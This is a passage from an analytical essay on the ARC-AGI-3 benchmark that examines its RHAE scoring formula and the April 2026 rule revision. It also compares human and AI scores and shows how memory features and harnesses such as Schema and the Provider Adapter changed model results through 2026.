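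That subtraction mixes two scales, panel solvability for people and RHAE for AI, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the time. The foundation did not publish an average RHAE for its human testers, so at launch nobody could say how a typical person would have scored on the AI measure.

### From moves to a score

A move is any action that affects the game. Reasoning, calling tools and running code don't count as moves, however much a model does of them. According to *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), which sets out the rules formally, restarting a level counts as one move, and the moves from the abandoned attempt still count.

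It is less clear how the foundation counted restarts for people. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions that some testers restarted a level after finding the solution, to improve their efficiency. Restarting would have helped only if it reset the move count. If it did, the human baselines are stricter than they look, because they leave out moves people made while working out the level.

For each level that an AI completes, the foundation divides the action baseline h by the AI's own number of moves a, and squares the result:

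level score = (h ÷ a)²

With a baseline of 10 moves, an AI gets 100 percent for using 10, 25 percent for using 20 and 4 percent for using 50. In March, a level score could not exceed 100 percent. An AI scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

The level scores then go into a weighted average for each game. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so if s₁ is the score on the first level and s₆ the score on the last,

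game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + 6 × s₆) ÷ 21.

Players have to complete the levels in order, so an AI that stops after level four of a six-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or 48 percent. Overall RHAE is the plain average of the game scores, so a ten-level game counts as much as a six-level one.

In official tests, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* illustrates the formula with an AI that takes 100 moves against a baseline of 10 and scores 1 percent. On the official leaderboard, the same AI would be stopped after 50 moves and score zero.

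The table applies these rules to different ways of playing one six-level game.

| How the AI plays | Share of levels completed | Score without squaring | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six levels at baseline speed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All six levels with 1.5 times the baseline moves | 100% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| All six levels with twice the baseline moves | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| First four levels at baseline speed | 66.7% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
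| First four levels with twice the baseline moves | 66.7% | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| First level only, at baseline speed | 16.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| First level only, with five times the baseline moves | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

An AI that finishes the whole game in twice as many moves as the baseline gets about half the score of one that matches the baseline through level four and then stops. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to measure how quickly a system learns. Someone who wants to know whether AI can work out the game at all would probably rank the two the other way round.

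An AI that reaches the limit of five times the baseline on one level also loses its chance at every later level. This can lower its score far more than losing the level itself, since a level completed that slowly earns only 4 percent. Suppose an AI needs 60 moves for a first level with a baseline of 10, but then knows the game well enough to play the other five at baseline speed. It would score 95 percent without the limit and zero with it. The foundation introduced the limit because testing one model on a full set of games could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and it concedes that the limit may lower scores somewhat. Human testers had a time limit but no limit on moves.

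### The designers' reasons and the critics' objections

The baseline attracted the most criticism. At launch, the foundation set it separately for each level as the second-lowest number of moves among ten first-time players. The foundation wanted to discard the single best result as an outlier but keep a strong human standard. Critics objected that an AI exactly as good as the average tester would score well below 100 percent.

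They were right, and the standard is stricter than it sounds because the second-best player is chosen separately for each level. Suppose ten players are equally skilled and their results differ only by luck. Each has a 20 percent chance of being among the top two on any given level, and a 0.2⁶ chance, or one in 15,625, of doing so on all six levels of a game. In March, a full score required this. Real players differ in skill, so the best would manage it more often. Still, few testers can have scored 100 percent on even one game by the measure the foundation used for AI, and it is very unlikely that anyone did so on every game they tried.

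The squaring was the other main target of criticism, because it shrinks the credit for partial success. RHAE adapts Success weighted by Path Length, a robotics measure that gives a robot 50 percent if it reaches its destination by a route twice as long as the shortest one. The foundation thought 50 percent was too generous for an AI that needs twice as many moves as a person, so it squared the ratio to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. It also wanted trial and error to score poorly, which is understandable after search programs had won the 2025 preview. If a program needed ten times as many moves as a person and were allowed to continue that long, it would get 1 percent for the level with squaring and 10 percent without it.

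The foundation's other choices are easier to defend. It gives the first level the least weight because players can sometimes win it by luck. That level counts for even less in longer games, such as the ten-level lf52, where it makes up 1.8 percent of the total. Scoring each level separately stops the long levels from dominating. In vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 moves and the first takes fewer than five, so if the foundation added up all the moves, a player who used 10 percent more moves on the sixth would lose as much as one who used twice as many on the first. Without a cap, an AI that found a two-move shortcut through a 20-move level would get a ratio of ten, which squares to a level score of 10,000 percent and could make up for poor scores on every other level.

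A more basic problem is that RHAE combines completion and efficiency in one number, so very different performances can get the same score. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, a model would score 0.26 percent by completing three of the 55 first levels in the baseline number of moves, 12 of them in twice as many, or all 55 in about 4.3 times as many. The foundation could remove the ambiguity by listing the number of levels completed next to each score.

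Chollet replied to a related complaint, that the low scores came from a bare test set-up and a minimal prompt. According to The Decoder, he argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to handle a new task without special guidance, since ordinary people can. This is a reasonable position on how to test models, but it doesn't answer the objection that the two launch scores measure different things. Ordinary people also fail to finish many of the games, which the 100 percent figure doesn't show.

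### The April revision

The foundation made two changes to the scoring on 14 April, less than three weeks after the launch, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It made the baseline the median number of moves among players who completed a level, and it raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 percent.

ARC Prize said it made the first change because of luck. In at least one level, players had to guess early on, and those who guessed wrong could no longer finish in the fewest possible moves, however well they played afterwards. When the baseline is the second-best result out of ten, it may come from someone who guessed right, and anyone who guessed wrong then loses points for bad luck. The median is less affected by lucky guesses.

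For an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the slower of the two middle results. With four or five finishers, the baseline is the third-best result. With two or three, it is the second-best, as it was under the old rule. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so the new rule did not change the baseline for their final levels, which carry the most weight.

The second change helps players who do very well overall but badly on one level. Under the old rule, a player could easily beat the baseline on five of six levels and still fall below 100 percent because of the sixth. Now a fast level can earn up to 115 percent and make up for a slow one. A game score still can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed, so an AI that stops after level four of six gets at most 48 percent, however fast it plays.

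The foundation's documents disagree on how the new cap works. In the text of *ARC-AGI-3*, the maximum for a level is 115 percent. The formula in the same paper limits the ratio h ÷ a to 1.15 and squares it afterwards, which would allow 132 percent. Other sources support the text. ARC Prize's documentation gives 1.15 as the most that a level can earn. *OPINE-World* (2026) squares the ratio first and then applies the cap, and describes this as the implementation behind the official scorecards. Lehmann and colleagues and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) give the same version:

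level score = the smaller of (h ÷ a)² and 1.15.

The paper's formula is almost certainly a mistake. An AI reaches the real cap by using about 7 percent fewer moves than the baseline, such as 93 instead of 100.

The difference can matter for strong players. An AI might play the first five levels of a six-level game with 15 percent fewer moves than the baseline but need twice the baseline on the last. It would score 79 percent under the March rule, 89 percent under the current rule, and a perfect score under the paper's formula. At launch, no AI system played nearly well enough for this to matter.

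Since ARC Prize changed the scoring, an AI that earns the maximum on the first five levels can use 26 percent more moves than the baseline on the sixth and still get 100 percent for the game. ARC Prize's statement that an AI with 100 percent has matched or beaten the median player's efficiency on every level is therefore not quite true anymore.

The revised technical report of 20 April also has new scores for the launch models:

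| Model | Score at launch | Score in the revised report | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% | +0.10 |

The new rules explain at most some of these changes. For the same recorded moves, a median baseline and a higher cap can't lower a score, but GPT-5.4's score fell. Rounding doesn't explain the fall, since 0.26 rounds to 0.3. Grok apparently completed nothing at first, so a more generous baseline couldn't have raised its score. The foundation must have rerun some of the models, changed some of the games, or corrected something. It republished 15 of the public games on the day it changed the scoring, so it may have revised hidden ones too.

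The score changes also reflect very little additional play. Completing the first level of a six-level game at baseline speed adds about 0.09 points to a model's score on the 55 games. Opus 4.6 doubled its score and moved from third place to first with a gain equal to about three such levels. A ranking that depends on three easy levels provides almost no evidence about which model is better.

ARC Prize put the net effect of both rule changes at about half a point, for people as well as for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the largest rise is a quarter of a point and the average is less than a tenth. A half-point effect seems even less likely for people. According to *Workspace Optimization*, the combined baselines of the 15 republished games rose 11.3 percent, from 9,215 moves to 10,253, though some of this came from changes to the games (cn04, for example, went from five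 levels to six). If every baseline rose by 11.3 percent, someone who matches the new baseline on every level would score 100 percent now but would have scored 81 percent under the old one. ARC Prize doesn't explain which people or systems its half a point refers to.

### What an average tester would score

Critics wanted to know what a typical tester would get if the foundation scored people by the same method as AI systems, but they could only guess until the human data was released in April. Under that method, for example, someone who completes 60 percent of a game by weight, using 1.5 times the baseline moves, scores 0.6 ÷ 1.5², or 27 percent.

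The first published estimate of the average human score came from OpenAI. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. They used the official gameplay logs but don't describe the calculation. OpenAI's models had done badly on the test, which gave the company an obvious interest in a low human score, so it is worth checking whether 48 percent is plausible.

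The human data that ARC Prize released allow a rough check. For each public game, they list how many levels each of the ten most successful testers completed, which determines the highest score that tester could have got. For instance, a tester who completed four of six levels could have got at most 48 percent. Averaging these maximums over the testers of each game and then over the 25 games gives between 59 and 64 percent. The result is a range because some games had more than ten testers, and the data omit the rest, who may have completed anywhere from no levels to as many as the tenth tester did.

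The average tester would therefore have scored about 60 percent if they had played every level they completed at baseline speed. OpenAI's estimate implies that slower play lowered scores by another 11 to 16 points. That seems about right, since roughly half of the people who complete a level are slower than the median by definition, and those who are faster gain little or nothing.

It applies only to the public games and presumably uses the median baseline. The average would have been lower with the second-best baseline used at launch, and might also be lower on the hidden games if those are harder for people.

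### How much of the gap came from the formula

The squaring in the formula lowered AI scores, but by a factor of five at most on any level, because an AI gets no credit for a level that takes more than five times the baseline moves. Without squaring, GPT-5.4 would have scored no more than 1.3 percent at launch, and Gemini 3.1 Pro no more than 1.9 percent.

If the foundation had ignored efficiency and given full credit for every completed level, the factor would be 25 instead of five. The two models would then have scored at most 6.5 and 9.3 percent, and would have reached those limits only if they had completed each of their levels just before the foundation stopped them. Dropping the extra weight for later levels could raise the limits further, since a model could in principle have completed the first level of every game. With six levels per game, GPT-5.4 could have completed at most about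 a fifth of all levels.

The models' recorded games suggest that the true share was much lower. Level counts for the launch models don't seem to be available, but in May 2026 ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly newer models playing the public games. Both models still scored below 1 percent on the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 at 0.18 percent.

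Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves and scored 2.04 percent for the game. From the formula, the baseline must have been 28 moves, so the model took only about a third more moves than a median finisher. Full credit for the level would have raised its game score to 3.57 percent. It also completed the first level of ar25, but took more than four times the baseline number of moves and scored 0.15 percent, where full credit would have been 2.78 percent. Inefficiency greatly reduced the ar25 score, but the model failed the second level of both games, so it would have scored under 4 percent in each even if efficiency had not counted, as long as later levels kept their extra weight. The other runs that ARC Prize describes in detail scored zero.

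If Opus 4.7 completed only those two levels, its total was 2 of the 183 public levels. The table compares it with people on that assumption. Every row except the first uses the same public games for both.

| Measure | People | AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch claim (panel solvability for people, RHAE for AI) | 100% | 0.26% | 99.7 |
| Levels completed | 63% | 1% | 62 |
| Average RHAE | 48% | 0.1% | 48 |
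| Games finished | 42–45% | 0% | 42–45 |

On all the like-for-like measures, the gap is between 42 and 62 points. Roughly half of the launch gap therefore came from comparing a pooled human result with the score of a single AI system. The squaring, which critics attacked at least as much, added about one point. The gap would have been smaller if both sides were measured by RHAE than if both were measured by levels completed, because the RHAE formula lowers human scores too.

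One consistent measure does give a gap of about 100 points. If a game counts as solved when at least two players finish it, people solved every game and the AI systems apparently solved none. But this measure pools the results of hundreds of people and only a handful of models, so it doesn't show how one person compares with one model.

The recordings also show that the models mostly failed because they didn't understand the games, and only rarely because they understood them but played slowly. ARC Prize found that they often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another pour the paint, but it never combined the two and scored zero. It passed the first level of ka59 partly by luck,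 while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. On the second level, it had to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking on the targets.

A formula that gave more credit for slow play would not have raised the scores for failures like these. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more moves than people, even in games it could finish. By September 2026, ARC Prize had concluded that this was true of brute-force methods, but that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

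## May to August 2026: how much of the gap came from the software around the model

The first models to play ARC-AGI-3 failed mainly because they misunderstood the games, but no one could tell from their scores whether a better harness (the software around the model) would have helped. Developers then ran several leading models in different harnesses. One model's score on the public games ranged from 13 to 97 percent, depending on the harness.

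### 160 recorded games

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* provides the most detailed evidence on the early failures, based on 160 recordings of the two models. The foundation's staff wrote a strategy for each game and had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare it with the models' reasoning. The agents then looked for mistakes that recurred across games and models, and a person checked the findings.

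ARC Prize found three patterns of failure. It calls one the most common but gives no counts, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the low scores.

Most often, a model worked out what an action did but not how to use it to win. In cn04, the player must move and rotate pieces so their connectors meet. By move 23, Opus 4.7 had correctly worked out that it could rotate a piece and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by move 60 it had misread the top row of the screen as showing its progress.

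The models also mistook games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, where the player has to match a key to a target, as Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. People make this kind of mistake too. A player in the study by Liu and colleagues took an object for a Mario pipe but dropped the idea when it didn't work, whereas the models kept making moves based on theirs.

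In other runs, a model won a level without learning enough to win the next. In ar25, the player moves pieces and mirror lines until the reflections match a target. Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by its fourth move and won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at move 227 that the mirror line could move too, but then invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes.

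The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't stick with them. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect and then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 struggles to turn its observations into a theory. But a model that loses its reasoning after every move might behave the same way, because it would have to keep guessing what kind of game it was playing. The recordings can't show which explanation is right. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which it prompted the model to describe its thinking, and the model may have played differently in those.

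### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.78 percent on the semi-private games. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the test cost close to $20,000 and that Sol was the first model to finish a game in ARC Prize's official tests. ARC Prize's analysis, which he quotes, found that Sol almost always worked out a game's main mechanics but failed when it had to combine them into a longer plan. In lp85, for example, it identified the need to move one piece out of the way before moving another. Alberto argued that getting to 50 percent would take better memory and a better harness rather than a smarter model.

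OpenAI tested a version of this idea later that month. Bigio and Sanders read some of Sol's attempts and found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

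That limit is low for these games. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 screens. The human baselines for the 15 games that the foundation republished in April average nearly 700 moves per game. A model that took that many moves would lose access to the first level long before it reached the last.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The first lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, has the model summarise a long conversation so that the harness doesn't have to cut off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the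 official tests, Sol completed all six levels.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is good because both conditions used the same model and games. If Sol had seen the public games in training, that was true in both conditions. OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for the two settings, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the retained reasoning and how much from the summaries.

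The two settings explain much more of the gap between Sol and humans if the human score is the average tester's rather than the official one. OpenAI puts the average tester at 48 percent on the public games, 34.7 points ahead of Sol, and the two settings closed 25 of those points, or nearly three-quarters. Against the official human score of 100 percent, they closed only 29 percent of the gap.

The effect may have been much smaller for the models available at launch. GPT-5.5's official score was 0.43 percent, and tripling that would still leave it below 1.5 percent. Better memory helps a model only if it has worked out something worth remembering, and Sol usually had.

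Anthropic's Opus 5 set the official record five days before OpenAI published its experiment. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives its score as 30.16 percent and notes that it finished five public games no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Sol's 38.3 percent, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so 38.3 percent probably overstates what it would have scored on the semi-private set. Sol's official results are hard to reconcile with the expectation in ARC Prize's current policy that models will do better on the semi-private games.

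### Tools that the human testers didn't have

OpenAI's experiment gave Sol a better memory but no tools. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also ran Sol in Codex, where it could run code and keep notes in files, and in their own harness of the same name. The table shows Sol's scores on the public games at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Harness | What it adds | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
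| Official harness | – | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's version of it | Keeps reasoning, summarises long histories | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex | Runs code, keeps notes in files | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Schema | Tests a simulation of the game and plans with it | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

Codex normally also uses OpenAI's two memory settings, so each harness broadly builds on the one above it. The first 25 points came from giving the model access to its earlier reasoning, which people have anyway. The other 58 came from tools, and ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

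In Schema, the model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The harness runs every recorded move through this program and reports wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct the program. The model can then use the program to search for a sequence of moves that should win. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one. On the third level of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue because of a colour-changing object that the program had left out. The harness stopped there, so the model could add the missing rule.

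Simulating the game is particularly useful under RHAE because only moves in the real game count. A model with an accurate simulation can try thousands of moves without affecting its score, while a person has to imagine them. With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 percent on the public games and finished all 25, using 57 percent as many moves as the human baselines. The same model scored 58.7 percent in Claude Code.

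Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines and allowed 2,000 moves per game. The full system scored 72.9 percent. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8 percent, and letting plans continue after a wrong prediction lowered it to 52.4 percent. In a run where plans could continue, the model treated single-use refueling stations as reusable on the second level of ls20. It made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

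An agent can also get a high score without a built-in game simulator. NVIDIA built its agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to write faster code for graphics chips and later connected it to ARC-AGI-3. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck, but NVIDIA chose not to give it a special component for simulating games. With Opus 5, AVO scored 100 percent on the public games and completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves.

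NVIDIA itself warns against crediting AVO with the 70 points between this score and Opus 5's official score. The reasoning settings differed, and the official score comes from other games. The agent's transfer from chip code to games is better evidence that it is general, though NVIDIA took several ideas for the game interface from VISTA, another system for playing ARC-AGI-3.

Harnesses of this kind existed before the launch. The foundation had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on the full public set. The Duke University harness lets a model search its game logs and analyse them with Python scripts. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of tr87 but stayed at 0 on bp35.

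The foundation took such results as clear evidence that a harness's success on games its builders know doesn't carry over to games they haven't seen. These two examples don't show that, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness still scored 97.1 percent on tr87. bp35 is also much harder for people, so the harness may have failed on it just because the game is hard. Only two of 14 testers finished bp35, while ARC Prize reports that six of 12 finished tr87.

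ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 50.2 percent on the public games for the Duke team's agent, slightly above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The entry is dated 13 March 2026, 12 days before the launch at which ARC Prize announced that frontier AI scored 0.26 percent. If both the date and the score are right, a model that existed before the launch could play the public games about as well as a typical person once it had suitable software. Memory and code tools don't guarantee such a score. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to play the games with both, and it scored 5.2 percent. The leaderboard doesn't list the underlying models, so the difference could come from the model or from how well each agent's software suits the games.

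### Should a harness count?

All these harness scores come from the public games, and most come from the developers themselves. By the end of July, the community leaderboard listed three systems scoring 99 percent or more, at costs from $400 to $2,986. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these entries and keeps them off its official leaderboard.

One reason is that developers can study the public games and adapt their software to them. The foundation built as much human intelligence as possible into its entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3 percent. The foundation also objects to more general preparation for this type of game, such as writing strategies into a harness or training on many imitations. It compares an official test to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no external tools. On this view, a high score with a specially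 built harness partly reflects the builder's cleverness.

The 2026 offline competition gives a strong reason not to trust a public score on its own. The competition uses hidden games, and the developer who came third at the end of June found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard position (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, 2026).

But the same contest gives some evidence against the idea that good harnesses mostly contain their builders' insights. The winner, Tufa Labs, used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools lowered its results, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. The third-place developer also scored best with all the extra components switched off.

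Schema's results on other benchmarks also suggest that it does more than encode tricks for ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench is a set of text games in which the player has to discover hidden rules without losing too many lives. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. Schema helped less when the model did more reasoning itself.

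Critics of the official test make a different argument, that people have an unfair advantage because they can remember and the model can't. momom2 compares the ban on harnesses to forbidding a model to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. A tester in San Francisco who had just worked out that a switch rotates the key would still know it on the next move and remember why they were heading for the switch. The official harness took that kind of memory away from the model, even though the test measured how efficiently the model learned.

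The foundation's prompt did give models a way to remember. It explained that a model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so Sol could have written out its plans there. But OpenAI trains its models to do most of their thinking in private messages that stay in the conversation, and Sol left only brief notes in its replies. The official score therefore depended partly on how well a model adapts its note-taking to an unfamiliar interface. An ideal general system would presumably do this well, but human testers never had to, so a model that fails at it hasn't necessarily failed at anything that people succeeded at.

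The critics have the better case on memory, because remembering one's own thoughts isn't special preparation. The case for code tools is weaker, because a model that can search a simulation for the shortest solution may need less planning skill than a person who has to find it in their head. A test of what AI systems can accomplish should still allow the tools, but it would no longer compare them with people under equal conditions.

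### Where Chollet draws the line

The Decoder reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI's experiment by ruling out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. Providers would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue" but found acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. From September, the foundation reported scores both with its own minimal harness and with providers' memory features.

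This settles the dispute about OpenAI's two settings, which clearly pass, and removes a possible disadvantage for OpenAI. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's official lead over Sol came from the interface.

Chollet's distinction works less well for tools. Codex and Claude Code are general products that their makers didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3, so they should pass his two criteria, and they raised scores well beyond what memory alone achieved. Yet ARC Prize turns off code execution by default. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since the human testers had no such tools, but it rests on equal conditions, which is a separate criterion from the software's origin.

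AVO is also an awkward case because NVIDIA built the agent for another purpose but adapted its interface to these games. A similar question came up soon after the launch, when the AI company Symbolica announced a public-set result with its own harness. In a discussion of the announcement, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter asked whether ChatGPT and Gemini also count as harnesses, since they can call tools while they answer.

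The boundary between a model and its harness also moves over time. Outside researchers first got models to reason step by step by changing the prompt, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it without being prompted. The foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into commercial models in the same way. momom2 predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would become fairly trivial once developers trained models to set up their own harness at the start of a task. A method that the official leaderboard excludes one year could then count as part of the model the next, even though the combined system plays no better.

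Preparation can also happen in training, where outsiders can't inspect it. The foundation says it wants to discount scores that come from training on similar games, but Chollet's distinction applies only to the software around a model. Without a special harness, Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as Sol, and ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on the skills such games require, since it developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public.

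Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It also roughly tied with Fable 5 on Witness, though it had clearly beaten Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

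Kamradt replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. He argued that one weak game could be an isolated setback, and noted that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Two puzzles are too few to decide the question. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly on Witness, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expected developers to put the most training effort into the best-known test first.

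## September to December 2026: AI reaches the human baseline

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published two scores for it on the semi-private games the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The best score at the benchmark's launch, just over five months earlier, had been 0.37 percent.

### What each harness lets the model keep

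The Standard harness is the minimal interface in which GPT-5.6 Sol had played. It keeps the earlier screens and the model's visible replies, including any optional notes the model writes in response to the prompt. It discards the model's private reasoning and, eventually, the oldest turns.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's provider offers. For Astra, these are summaries of long histories and reasoning retained in a form ARC Prize can't read. OpenAI had tried both on Sol in July.

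ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The costs are for a full run of the semi-private set, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
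| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effort setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where the highest and lowest scores are 3.2 points apart, less than two games out of 55. With the Standard harness, more effort generally helps a lot, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it would do some of that thinking in private, and the harness would discard it.

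The bottom row also suggests that the most important memory feature is summarising old turns instead of dropping them. At that setting, Astra scored 61.5 points higher with the Adapter than with the Standard harness. If Astra did no private reasoning there, the Adapter had none to preserve, so most of the difference would have to come from the summaries.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 percent score and describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. Many people then compared this score with Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is the 62.7 percent it got on that harness.

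Constantin's title goes too far, though. Retained reasoning and summaries had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, a gain of 25 points, compared with 37 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added about 49 points without these features and 62 with them. The comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, but the new model seems to have contributed more than the harness. Sol could not have got near 99.9 percent with better memory alone.

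### Taking the harness apart

OpenAI's July experiment had not separated the effects of the two memory features. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) changed one feature at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The scores are RHAE percentages from one counted run per game.

| Harness | ft09 | sb26 | r11l | cd82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
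| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, doesn't invite notes | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises, keeps reasoning, doesn't invite notes | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes closed 86 percent of the gap between the two official harnesses, without any access to earlier reasoning. The effect of retained reasoning is much less clear. Going by the last two rows, it adds 35 points, but that figure depends heavily on ft09. An earlier run of ft09 in the third configuration scored 71.4 before ending in an error, and Lencevicius replaced it with the run that scored 18.1. Two runs of the same game with the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. He also chose games where the Adapter was known to help, so the gap is probably smaller on a typical game. The table does support the claim that summarising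 helps, since all four games improved when the harness stopped dropping old turns.

A simpler experiment in the same study shows why dropping old turns does so much damage. Lencevicius gave a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, 200 short artificial tasks in which it needed a fact from much earlier. With a harness that dropped old turns, the model succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5 percent of the time if it couldn't, slightly below the 10 percent expected from guessing.

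ARC-AGI-3 has a lot of information of the second kind. A player who works out what a switch does on level two can't go back later to check. Inviting the model to take notes is supposed to prevent this loss, but in the artificial tasks it raised success only to 28.5 percent, because the model usually hadn't written down the fact it later needed. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness provides all the information required to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. That is accurate, but the model has to decide before it knows which information it will need.

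The gap between the two harnesses is also wider on later levels. In ARC Prize's own runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games, the model completed 83 percent of the first and second levels it reached with the Standard harness and 94 percent with the Adapter. From the fourth level on, it completed 58 percent with the Standard harness and 84 percent with the Adapter. Lencevicius cautions that these rates mostly reflect where each run ended, so they don't prove that memory becomes more important as a game goes on. But later levels have more weight in the score, so models lose a lot of points when a harness makes them stop early.

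### Fewer moves than the median finisher

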